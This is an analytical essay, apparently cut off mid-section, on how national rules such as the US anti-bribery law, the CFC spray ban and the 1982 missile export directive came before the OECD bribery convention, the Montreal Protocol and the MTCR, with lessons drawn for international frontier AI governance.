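# When national technology rules came before international agreements, and what this means for frontier AI

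## How a national rule can lead to an international agreement

Governments often regulate a dangerous technology at home before any international agreement covers it. A legislature or agency restricts a chemical, a type of experiment or an export for the firms and people under its authority. Other states may later agree to the same restriction, copy it without an agreement, or ignore it.

Several international agreements grew out of national rules. This is surprising because the first state to adopt a rule imposes costs on its own firms that foreign competitors avoid, while much of the benefit (a cleaner atmosphere, fewer missiles for sale) goes to everybody. One well-documented example comes from outside technology. In 1977 the US Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Other rich countries had no such law,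 and some let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes (Brewster 2017, *Enforcing the FCPA*). Twenty years later the main exporting countries signed a convention against foreign bribery.

Many people now want international rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) treats it as unclear whether treaties could or should provide them. A legislature considering a costly rule for its own AI developers therefore has reason to ask whether going first makes a wider agreement more likely or only helps foreign rivals.

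### The terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once they have consented to it, usually by ratification. Treaties may be called conventions, protocols or agreements, but basically the same rules apply to all of them, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. One example is the 1997 bribery convention sponsored by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies.

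A non-binding arrangement is a political commitment between states that creates no legal duty. For example, the 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) coordinate their limits on missile exports under what they call an informal political understanding.

An international regime is the set of shared rules, bodies and habits by which states handle one problem, with or without a treaty. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) distinguishes regimes from agreements, which are often one-off bargains. One of his examples is the protection of foreign diplomats. Governments do bug embassies, but they do it secretly and so leave the principle unchallenged.

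A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties, and a protocol is a second treaty that adds specific limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a framework convention, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol is its protocol.

A free rider is a state that benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives climate change as an example. All nations would be better off if they all limited their emissions, but each has an incentive to let the others do it.

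### What going first costs

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate who gains and who loses. Two countries, Home and Abroad, each have one firm selling the same product. Each firm earns 100 if neither country regulates. Complying with a safety rule costs a firm 10, and if only one firm complies, it loses another 15 in sales to its rival. Each unregulated firm causes harm worth 15 in each country.

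| Who has the rule | Home firm's profit | Abroad firm's profit | Home's total after harm | Abroad's total after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Home only | 75 | 115 | 60 | 100 |
| Abroad only | 115 | 75 | 100 | 60 |
| Both | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose Home regulates alone, and its firm's earnings fall from 100 to 75. Repeal would bring them back to 100, a gain of 25, while a matching rule in Abroad would bring them to 90, a gain of 15, so the firm would prefer repeal. But if lobbying has a 25% chance of winning repeal and a 50% chance of getting the rule adopted in Abroad, the expected gains are 6.25 and 7.5, and the firm does better to lobby for adoption in Abroad. A regulated industry is likely to support an international agreement only when it thinks the national rule is unlikely to be repealed.

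The two countries face a free-rider problem. Both prefer the outcome where each has a rule (90 each) to the one where neither does (70 each). Yet each does better without a rule, whatever the other does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if the other has no rule, and 100 rather than 90 if the other has one. Abroad will sign only if something changes these numbers or the way governments see them.

### Four routes from the rule to the agreement

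**Level-playing-field pressure** starts when a costly national rule puts home firms at a disadvantage. They complain to their government, which finds the rule hard to repeal and tries to get foreign rivals put under the same rule. For example, American companies said the 1977 anti-bribery act handicapped them, and in 1988 Congress told the executive branch to seek similar laws abroad. The Senate Banking Committee's report *The International Anti-Bribery Act of 1998* (1998) cited a Commerce Department count of alleged bribery by foreign firms in about 180 contracts since mid-1994, worth nearly $80 billion. These allegations sustained the companies' complaint, though the committee conceded that nobody could calculate the real losses with certainty.

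The director of IBM's Berlin office said that most German businessmen wanted to end bribery but did not want to stop before other countries did (*29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery*, Los Angeles Times, 1997). A joint commitment addresses that worry because the countries agree to stop together.

In the second route, the **template**, negotiators copy the text, thresholds or lists of a national rule into the agreement. They need a draft, and a law already in force has definitions that officials and courts have applied. The state that wrote the law also benefits because it has less to change at home. How much negotiators borrow varies. The bribery convention's central offence resembles that of the 1977 American act, but the negotiators went further, and Congress had to amend the act in five respects to fit the convention. One amendment extended the act to foreign persons who further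 a bribe while in the United States.

**Market-access pressure** makes entry to a large market, or supply from it, depend on meeting the rule. In the table, Abroad has 100 when Home regulates alone. If Home then shuts Abroad's firm out of its market and the firm loses 20, Abroad is left with 80 and would do better to adopt the rule and have 90. A threatened loss of less than 10 would not change Abroad's choice. The United States has often used this method. DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, examined 13 American laws that restricted or threatened to restrict imports to make other countries follow conservation measures. Such pressure can produce compliance without an agreement. It leads to an agreement when the target states would rather negotiate a rule than follow one written by a foreign legislature.

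The last route is **demonstrating that the rule is affordable**. Before a rule exists, its opponents can predict that it will be ruinous, and nobody has figures to contradict them. Once firms comply, their actual costs can be measured, and they have often found cheaper ways to comply. Suppose compliance in the example turns out to cost 2 instead of 10, and lost sales shrink in proportion, from 15 to 3. Home now gets 80 from regulating alone, compared with 70 if neither country regulates. If the other country already regulates, Home gets 98 by joining it and 88 by staying out. Each country then has reason to regulate whatever the other does, so an agreement mostly records what both would do anyway.

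Bribery is only a weak example of this. According to Brewster, General Electric, Boeing and Merck decided that anti-bribery policies were good business. But American agencies brought just 40 cases under the act between 1977 and 1996, and the law cost companies little partly because prosecutors seldom used it. We can therefore learn little from it about what an enforced law would cost them.

### The negotiator's two tables

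By any of these routes, a government has to reach a deal with other countries and then get it accepted at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries try to reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents (legislators, agencies, industries, unions) decide whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratify" for any process, formal or informal, that a country needs to endorse the deal or carry it out.

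Putnam's central concept is the win-set, which is the set of all possible international (Level I) agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home (Level II). A deal is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature at home would never accept further concessions, but it also raises the risk that the talks collapse. It also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the legislature refuses to honour it. Foreign governments that foresee this may not bother to negotiate.

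Putnam's model suggests that a national rule can make a later treaty easier to ratify, although he did not write about this case. A legislature that has already imposed a costly rule on its own firms gives up little by ratifying a treaty with the same rule, and its firms gain. The treaty is well inside the country's win-set, and other governments can see this. The Senate Banking Committee, for example, voted 18 to 0 to approve the bill implementing the bribery convention.

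The foreign win-set is the harder part. Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to extra public stimulus and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it through without foreign pressure. The pressure worked because that minority supported it. The same was true of bribery in France, where the government backed the OECD effort in part because it could not look soft on corruption while scandals were breaking at home.

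### When states push their environmental rules abroad

In her book *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre asks when the United States tries to spread its environmental rules to other countries, and when it succeeds. She studied American rules on endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries. Stevis (2001) summarizes her answers to both questions in a review of the book.

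The United States tries to get other countries to adopt its environmental rules when environmentalists and regulated firms both stand to gain. Environmentalists want more protection for the resource, and firms want their foreign competitors to bear the same burden. DeSombre found no case in which one group advanced an attempt without engaging the other's interests. She calls the alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", an older phrase for a coalition in which some back a rule for moral reasons and others for profit (Baptists wanted bars shut on Sundays, and so did people who sold illegal liquor). In a domestic example from the Cato Institute, eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated a federal statute that required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal.

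Target states adopt the rule when the United States credibly threatens sanctions and its market power over them in the goods concerned is large relative to what the rule would cost them. The alliance matters here too, because firms that would profit from shutting out a competitor will press the government to carry out its threat. Ozone was the most successful of the cases studied, while the attempt to get other countries to regulate tuna fishing in their own waters failed.

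DeSombre also found that policies with high legitimacy, such as those that states had adopted multilaterally, did no better than others. The target states' own environmental interest did not seem to decide the contentious cases either, but her study mostly picked up rules that other states resisted. It would have tended to miss cases where a state quietly adopted a rule because it saw a benefit. Stevis cautions that the theory treats the government as little more than a recipient of lobbying, although agencies sometimes lead, and that the experience of a dominant country may not apply to weaker ones.

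### Why "before" does not mean "because"

When a treaty follows a national rule, both may be effects of something else. A scientific finding can persuade one legislature in a year and thirty governments in ten, and the treaty might then have come without the early law. Power can also be the common cause. In Krasner's survey of the field, the sceptic Susan Strange argues that changes in bargaining power or in how states see their interests easily upset international regimes. On that view, a strong state's law and the later agreement could both reflect what that state wanted, with the law contributing little to the agreement.

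A trigger event, meaning an accident or discovery that suddenly makes governments willing to agree, can also make national rules seem more influential than they were. The rules may have existed for decades without leading to an agreement, and the event may be the main reason governments agreed. Even then, the rules may have shaped the agreement's terms.

Even in the bribery case, the national law does not fully explain the international agreement. Brewster concludes that the treaty rules almost certainly would not exist without the 1977 American law, but she also reports that the United States failed to get a binding agreement for two decades. In the 1970s a draft United Nations agreement failed because of Cold War disputes and a quarrel over payments to apartheid South Africa, and in trade talks other governments denied that corruption was a trade issue. Most of what had changed by the 1990s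 did not come from the United States. Researchers at the World Bank and elsewhere had studied the damage corruption does to poor countries, and there had been bribery scandals in Europe. Most likely, the 1977 law put the subject on the international agenda and kept it there, and the research and scandals determined when other governments agreed.

The American law helped to produce the convention, which in turn led the United States to enforce a law it had rarely used. American agencies brought 428 bribery cases in the two decades from 1997, more than ten times as many as in the previous two decades, because they could now pursue foreign companies as well as American ones.

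Four questions help to tell cause from sequence in any such case:

1. What did the national rule require, and of whom? A rule that cost nobody much cannot have created much pressure for a level playing field.
2. Who wanted other countries to adopt it, and why? Lobbying records and negotiating instructions can show this; a government's later account of its own success is weaker evidence.
3. What did the agreement take from the rule? Shared wording or identical thresholds point to a template, though two drafters can also borrow from the same scientists.
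4. What would probably have happened without the rule? Nobody can observe the answer, and Putnam admits that claims of this sort are harder to establish. Earlier failed attempts, the timing of accidents and discoveries, and the conduct of states that had no such rule all narrow the range of plausible answers.

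## Chlorofluorocarbons: from spray-can bans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and foam, and as solvents and spray-can propellants. They damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters ultraviolet light from the sun. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which began the worldwide reduction of CFCs. For most of the nine years in between, the American ban seemed unlikely to lead to an international agreement.

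### The 1974 warning

CFCs do not burn and are not toxic, so they were a welcome replacement for the gases in early refrigerators. They are also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount that the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air in the early 1970s and concluded that nearly all those ever released, about a billion pounds, were still there.

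In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up that atom and can react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss when Molina and Rowland spoke at a press conference. They said a 10% loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

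### The spray-can bans

American consumers reacted before the federal government did. Molina and Rowland had called for a boycott of CFC sprays, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Competitors followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required labels on them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) that releases from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of roughly 40% before any federal ban took effect.

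The chemical company DuPont had the most to lose. It owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, and the boycott put as much as 25% of its CFC business at risk. It asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for better science, and it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

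In May 1977 the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed to end non-essential use of CFC propellants. According to the CPSC announcement, companies would stop making CFCs for sprays on 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them two months later, and stop shipping the cans between states on 15 April 1979. The proposal covered between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the United States each year. The EPA expected the industry to lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. It also expected consumers to save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less.

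The agencies issued the final rule in March 1978 and kept this timetable. They exempted uses they considered essential, including some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, aircraft maintenance products and insecticides.

Sprays accounted for about 60% of American CFC emissions. The rest came from uses such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and the agencies said in 1977 that they would propose a second rule for these within a year. Congress gave the EPA the power to write one in a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* explains that the amendment let the agency's head regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health or welfare. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its controls to other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them altogether, but it did not turn the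 proposal into a rule.

Few other countries went as far as the United States. Sweden scheduled a ban on CFC sprays for 30 June 1979. Canada obtained voluntary reductions from its industry while it prepared regulations. Andersen and colleagues write that the Netherlands also had a ban, but in 1978 the EPA described only a labelling requirement there.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a much weaker measure in 1980. It required a 30% cut in CFC use in sprays from the 1976 level. Gill points out in *Lessons from Montréal* that use had already fallen by 28%, so the measure required almost no further cut.

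### Why the bans did not spread

The United States hosted a meeting of governments on CFCs in Washington in April 1977. West Germany hosted another in Bonn in December 1978 and invited the Soviet Union, Japan, Australia and the western European countries. Neither meeting produced binding limits. Most governments at the Washington meeting favoured voluntary measures, according to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019).

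Britain, France and Italy were the main opponents of limits. Their large CFC producers exported much of their output, while American producers sold mostly at home. European consumers had shown little interest in the ozone layer, so their governments heard mainly from industry. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Militello says European law allowed a ban only where the science was certain, while American law let regulators act on a reasonable suspicion.

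The American ban made agreement harder in two ways. It cut emissions from the largest user enough to level off the world total for a few years, so the problem looked less urgent. It also moved production to Europe. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The European Community became the leading producer, so it had more to lose from a treaty than before.

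New scientific estimates also weakened the case for regulation. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but its reports of 1982 and 1983 put the figure at 2% to 4%. Ronald Reagan's new administration disliked environmental regulation anyway. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

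American policy changed in 1983, after Reagan replaced the head of the EPA. The United States joined Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland in what became known as the Toronto Group, which wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The proposal required nothing new of the United States, which already had such a ban.

Sunstein reports that American industry organizations objected vigorously to the proposal for a worldwide ban, even though it would have put European rivals under the rule that American firms had been obeying for five years. They thought the proposal gave too much credit to speculative science, and they feared that it would lead to further controls on CFCs. If the 1978 ban had created pressure to level the playing field, American industry should have welcomed the proposal. Evidently, it was more worried about new rules at home than about how the 1978 ban affected competition.

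The Community responded in late 1984 with a draft that would ban new CFC production capacity. European firms had spare capacity, so they could have kept expanding output for years under such a cap. The Toronto Group objected that the cap would cut emissions too little, freeze market shares and penalize countries without surplus plants. It then offered to combine the two approaches. Each side had proposed a rule that its own firms could meet cheaply. The combination would have required new regulation from everybody, so the Community, the Soviet Union and Japan refused.

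This dispute is why the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, contains no limits. Its parties promised to cooperate in research and to take unspecified "appropriate" measures. It mentions CFCs only in an annex, among many substances that might affect the ozone layer. The conference did pass an American resolution that restarted talks to reach a binding protocol in 1987. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, regards the two-stage design as an advantage because official negotiations could begin while there was still little agreement on the science or the need to act.

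### What changed between 1985 and 1987

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Their measurements indicated a loss of about 40% between 1957 and 1984. Existing models had predicted only a slow decline.

Sources disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger because it drew public attention that a declining trend could not. Militello thinks its effect on the negotiations was negligible and gives more weight to the steady work of American scientists and to a 1986 international assessment. The cause of the hole was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal, so the hole cannot have settled the scientific argument. It could still have changed what American firms expected their government to do, and there is good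 evidence that these expectations changed.

The evidence concerns the second American rule, which had been dormant since 1980. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had helped Molina and Rowland publicize their findings in 1974, sued the EPA to compel stronger regulation of CFCs. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. By mid-1986, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating there.

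In a DuPont review in June 1986, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of the company's CFC division, and Mac McFarland, a company atmospheric scientist, calculated how the growth in production that DuPont now expected would affect ozone. CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown by more than use in sprays had fallen. In almost every scenario, the expected growth led to significant ozone loss, and they concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level. Steed and the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the industry's lobbying group, also believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

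The Alliance was founded in 1980 to resist the EPA's proposal. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits on CFCs, and DuPont then did the same. According to DeSombre, the firms changed position because they preferred uniform international rules to the alternative they expected, which was stricter domestic rules that would not bind their competitors.

Two months later the US government adopted a negotiating position far tougher than anything DuPont had asked for. It proposed an early freeze on the most harmful chemicals, followed by cuts in stages of 20%, 50% and about 90%. The government had given up on a worldwide ban on sprays because most countries would have refused it. Instead, it proposed to limit total emissions and let the market decide which uses to replace. It also proposed restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Congress also drafted trade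 restrictions against countries that did not share the burden. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

Some officials in the Reagan administration then attacked the position. Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, questioned the safety and cost of substitutes and wanted to wait for scientific consensus. He also objected that many producing countries might not join. Other opponents tried to add impossible conditions to the American position, such as refusing to ratify until every nation had agreed to firm controls.

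According to Militello, this failed because American business strongly supported a treaty. A cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers also helped, since it found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The State Department told Reagan that without a treaty the EPA would have to regulate alone, and he backed the negotiators.

European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes, and they accepted a limit on production only at a level that still allowed some growth. DeSombre finds no sign of secret research. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes around the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. In Montreal, delegates settled on a 50% cut, between the 95% cut that the United States wanted and the freeze that the European Community wanted.

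### What the protocol required

The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. It sets similar limits on production, with a small allowance for supplying developing countries.

| Substances | Limit, compared with 1986 | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs | 100% (a freeze) | mid-1989 |
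| Five CFCs | 80% | July 1993 |
| Five CFCs | 50% | July 1998 |
| Three halons (used to fight fires) | 100% (a freeze) | 1992 |

The last CFC cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of all parties' consumption of these CFCs. This was close to what the State Department and the EPA had wanted. They had argued that industry could meet a 20% cut with existing recycling methods, and that only the further 30% would make firms develop substitutes. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance by ten years.

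The protocol's baseline year, 1986, was already over, so no producer could raise its output to obtain a larger allowance. The protocol did make an exception for some factories already under construction. The baseline also gave no credit for reductions made before 1986.

Because the protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, it put countries that had moved early at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries each used 100 units of CFCs in 1974, half of it in sprays. One bans CFC sprays in 1978, and all other use stays constant in both countries. In 1986 they use 50 and 100 units, so the protocol eventually allows them 25 and 50. The late mover can make its whole cut by giving up CFC sprays, which have cheap substitutes, while the early mover has to halve its use in refrigeration and foam, where substitutes are expensive or do not exist yet. In practice, the United States escaped part of this penalty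 because its other uses had grown since 1978, raising its 1986 baseline.

A government considering early rules would have had reason to wait if it expected such a baseline. The American agencies could hardly have expected one in 1978, but a government regulating a technology today can foresee it.

The trade measures addressed the free-rider problem. Without them, a country could have stayed out of the protocol and taken over the production that its members gave up. The main provisions were these:

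- Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
- Within three years, the parties had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as some refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-parties unless they had objected to the list.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.
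- Parties had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and could not give new subsidies for such exports.

A country that had not joined the protocol could avoid the import bans by showing that it fully complied with the limits. The measures were therefore a form of market-access pressure, though the condition came from a treaty rather than one country's law. Andersen and colleagues think the measures worked well because much of the CFC use in developing countries was in factories that were owned by multinational companies from member states or made goods for export to those states.

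Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, according to the signature dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. Andersen and colleagues also count 24 nations, along with the European Commission, but the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists the United States and 22 others.

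Larger counts of the Montreal Protocol's signatories usually include those that signed after the opening day. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) shows that the protocol remained open for signature in Ottawa and then in New York until 15 September 1988. By then, 45 states, including the Soviet Union, and the European Economic Community had signed.

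### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein reproduces EPA estimates from the time that compare the Montreal Protocol with a case in which only the United States made the protocol's cuts. Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only American costs and benefits.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
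| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA projected would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. These figures are open to challenge because they extend almost two centuries ahead, they depend on a low discount rate (the rate at which an analyst reduces the value of future benefits), and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so even with a large error they would still have exceeded the costs.

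The United States therefore gained by acting alone, and gained 2.6 times as much if others joined, whereas Home lost by regulating alone in the previous section's two-country example. But acting alone would only have delayed the ozone loss. By 2100, other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing.

### Three explanations compared

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the protocol mainly to the interests of DuPont and a few other large producers. The loss of the spray market had left American firms with too many factories, and for more than a decade CFC prices had not risen faster than inflation. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so only governments could create a market for substitutes,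 and a treaty would create one worldwide.

This explains well why DuPont could accept a treaty, but not the timing. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes, yet it responded to the EPA's proposal by helping to found a lobby against it and stopping its own research. In the mid-1980s the profits from substitutes were still speculative, and the prospect of regulation had changed much more than the product's economics. Maxwell and Briscoe partly accept this, since they list the threat of domestic regulation among the causes and conclude that political pressure, science and economic incentives were all necessary.

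Sunstein compares the ozone agreement with the later Kyoto Protocol on climate and gives most weight to national costs and benefits. The United States pressed for the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it would spend. This helps explain why the American position survived the attack from inside the administration, and why so many countries later complied, some ahead of schedule.

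The cost-benefit explanation does not fit Europe well. Europeans also get skin cancer, and the available substitutes for sprays were cheap, so a similar calculation should have favoured controls there. Yet the European Community resisted them until the last weeks of the negotiations. Sunstein replies that governments act on the costs and benefits they perceive, and that the Europeans may have been badly informed. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends on who shaped those perceptions, which in Britain was largely ICI. The timing in Washington is also a problem for the explanation, because the Council of Economic Advisers' study helped to defend a position that the government had adopted months earlier.

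Militello sees the protocol as a way to export a level of protection that the United States already had. He considers it the last success of a tradition, dating from the New Deal of the 1930s, of spreading American regulation abroad, and a defeat for the deregulators around Reagan. The American proposal of 1983 fits this account almost perfectly, because the United States asked other countries to copy its ban on sprays and offered no new measures of its own.

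But that proposal failed. The 1987 protocol does not ban sprays, and it mentions earlier national measures only in its preamble. It limits total consumption, which no American rule did at the time. The United States had to issue new regulations in August 1988, using tradable allowances, to carry out the 50% cut, so the limits went from the treaty into American law. The United States did export its willingness to restrict a chemical before the proof was complete, which had been in the Clean Air Act since 1977.

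The three accounts can be reconciled. The cost-benefit figures show that it made sense for the United States to regulate alone, so firms had good reason to believe that it would. Firms that expected domestic regulation were better off with a treaty that also bound their competitors and created a market for substitutes. Militello's own evidence supports this reading, since the State Department used the prospect of unilateral regulation to persuade a president who disliked regulation.

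### The 1978 ban or the threatened rule?

The threat of a broader domestic rule was probably the main reason American producers changed their position on a treaty. They had lived under the 1978 ban for eight years without asking for one, and in 1983 they opposed an international version of the ban. They changed their position within months in 1986, when the broader rule seemed close. Even then, DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. It accepted the protocol's 50% cut because it expected American regulators acting alone to demand a faster phase-out.

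The ban on sprays still contributed to an international agreement. It made CFCs less profitable and so easier to give up, and it showed that a large economy could replace them in their biggest use. It also gave the United States some standing to ask others to act. But it calmed American public opinion, temporarily stopped the growth in world emissions and gave European producers a larger market to defend. Overall, the ban may have delayed an agreement as much as it helped.

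The finished rule created less pressure than the unfinished one because American firms had already paid for the ban on sprays by 1979. The market had moved to cheaper propellants, and a treaty could not bring back lost sales. The unfinished rule threatened costs that firms had not yet paid, in uses where they had no good substitute, and a treaty could still influence how quickly those costs came and whether foreign rivals would share them.

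The threat alone had not been enough in 1980, when the EPA made much the same proposal and the industry organized against it and won. By 1986, the ozone hole, new scientific assessments, the lawsuit and an EPA that wanted to act had together made the threat believable. Without the discoveries in Antarctica, the second rule might have remained a proposal for many more years.

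## Missile exports: from American controls to the Missile Technology Control Regime

In April 1987, five months before the Montreal Protocol, the United States and six allies announced that they would apply the same restrictions to missile exports. Their non-binding arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), closely followed a policy that the American government had adopted on its own in 1982.

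### How an export licence works

An export control is a national law that requires a licence to send listed goods or knowledge abroad (the United States now controls advanced AI chips this way). American exporters of missile technology apply to the State Department for military equipment and to the Commerce Department for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Arms Control* (1990), a study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes how Commerce handled an application in the late 1980s:

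1. A licensing officer checked a manual to see whether the item might be on the missile list and whether the buyer's country had a missile project that worried the intelligence agencies.
2. If so, an engineer at the department examined the item.
3. If the engineer thought the controls applied, a policy office reviewed the case. From mid-1989 the State Department also gave its views.
4. The policy office recommended approval or denial, or asked the exporter for more information. It could also make approval depend on a promise from the buyer's government about how the item would be used.

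Missile parts are difficult to control because most have other uses. The same flight controls and electronics can go into an airliner or a satellite. A rocket that launches satellites needs almost the same technology as a ballistic missile, so a government can develop a missile while saying it wants a space programme. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, quotes a 1980 warning from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that a foreign buyer could obtain American missile technology "component by component" through ordinary commercial licences.

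### What alarmed Washington

The United States had a policy on missile exports from at least 1964, and a 1972 directive banned exports of space launch technology. Neither led to an international agreement. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists four later events that particularly worried American officials:

- South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978.
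- Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979.
- India tested the SLV-3, a satellite launcher, in July 1980.
- The West German company OTRAG tested a rocket in Libya in 1981.

Several of the countries developing missiles also had nuclear programmes with suspected military aims. But all of them still depended on parts and expertise from a few industrial countries, so export controls had a chance of working if the other suppliers took part.

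On 30 November 1982 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 70 (NSDD-70), *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (White House, 1982). The directive banned exports that would contribute to a foreign country's strategic missile programme. It ordered agencies to adopt strict controls on guidance systems, propellants, engines, nozzles, re-entry equipment and missile structures. Officials could generally approve exports of dual-use equipment if its purpose was clearly civilian and it would help a missile programme at most marginally. Friendly states such as the United Kingdom could receive exemptions.

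The directive also told officials to find out what foreign suppliers were selling and to consult those suppliers' governments about what to restrict. The national policy therefore included the search for an international arrangement from the beginning. Refusing to sell a rocket engine achieves little if a French or Italian firm sells one instead. The American ban on CFC sprays, which did not begin with such a search, reduced American emissions whatever other countries did.

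American law made the controls depend even more on other suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) explains that the Commerce Department had to approve a licence if buyers could get enough goods of comparable quality from another country, so the department could not keep refusing licences for long unless foreign governments refused them too.

### Negotiating among the seven

The United States approached Britain first. By June 1983 it was meeting with Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany, the other members of the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies.

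The Pentagon initially wanted a treaty. *MTCR* (2018), a recollection by a former State Department official who worked on the early talks, says that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, had in mind something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. The allies replied that developing countries already resented the NPT as discriminatory and that a missile treaty would offend them further. They were more open to a group of supplier countries that would coordinate export policies.

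The allies also quarreled with Perle over COCOM, the committee through which Western countries controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. He kept pressing them to tighten it, and they did not want to give him another forum for doing so. The official who gave this account left the talks before they ended and mistakenly places the agreement after Reagan's presidency, so the account is better evidence of the early disputes than of how governments settled them.

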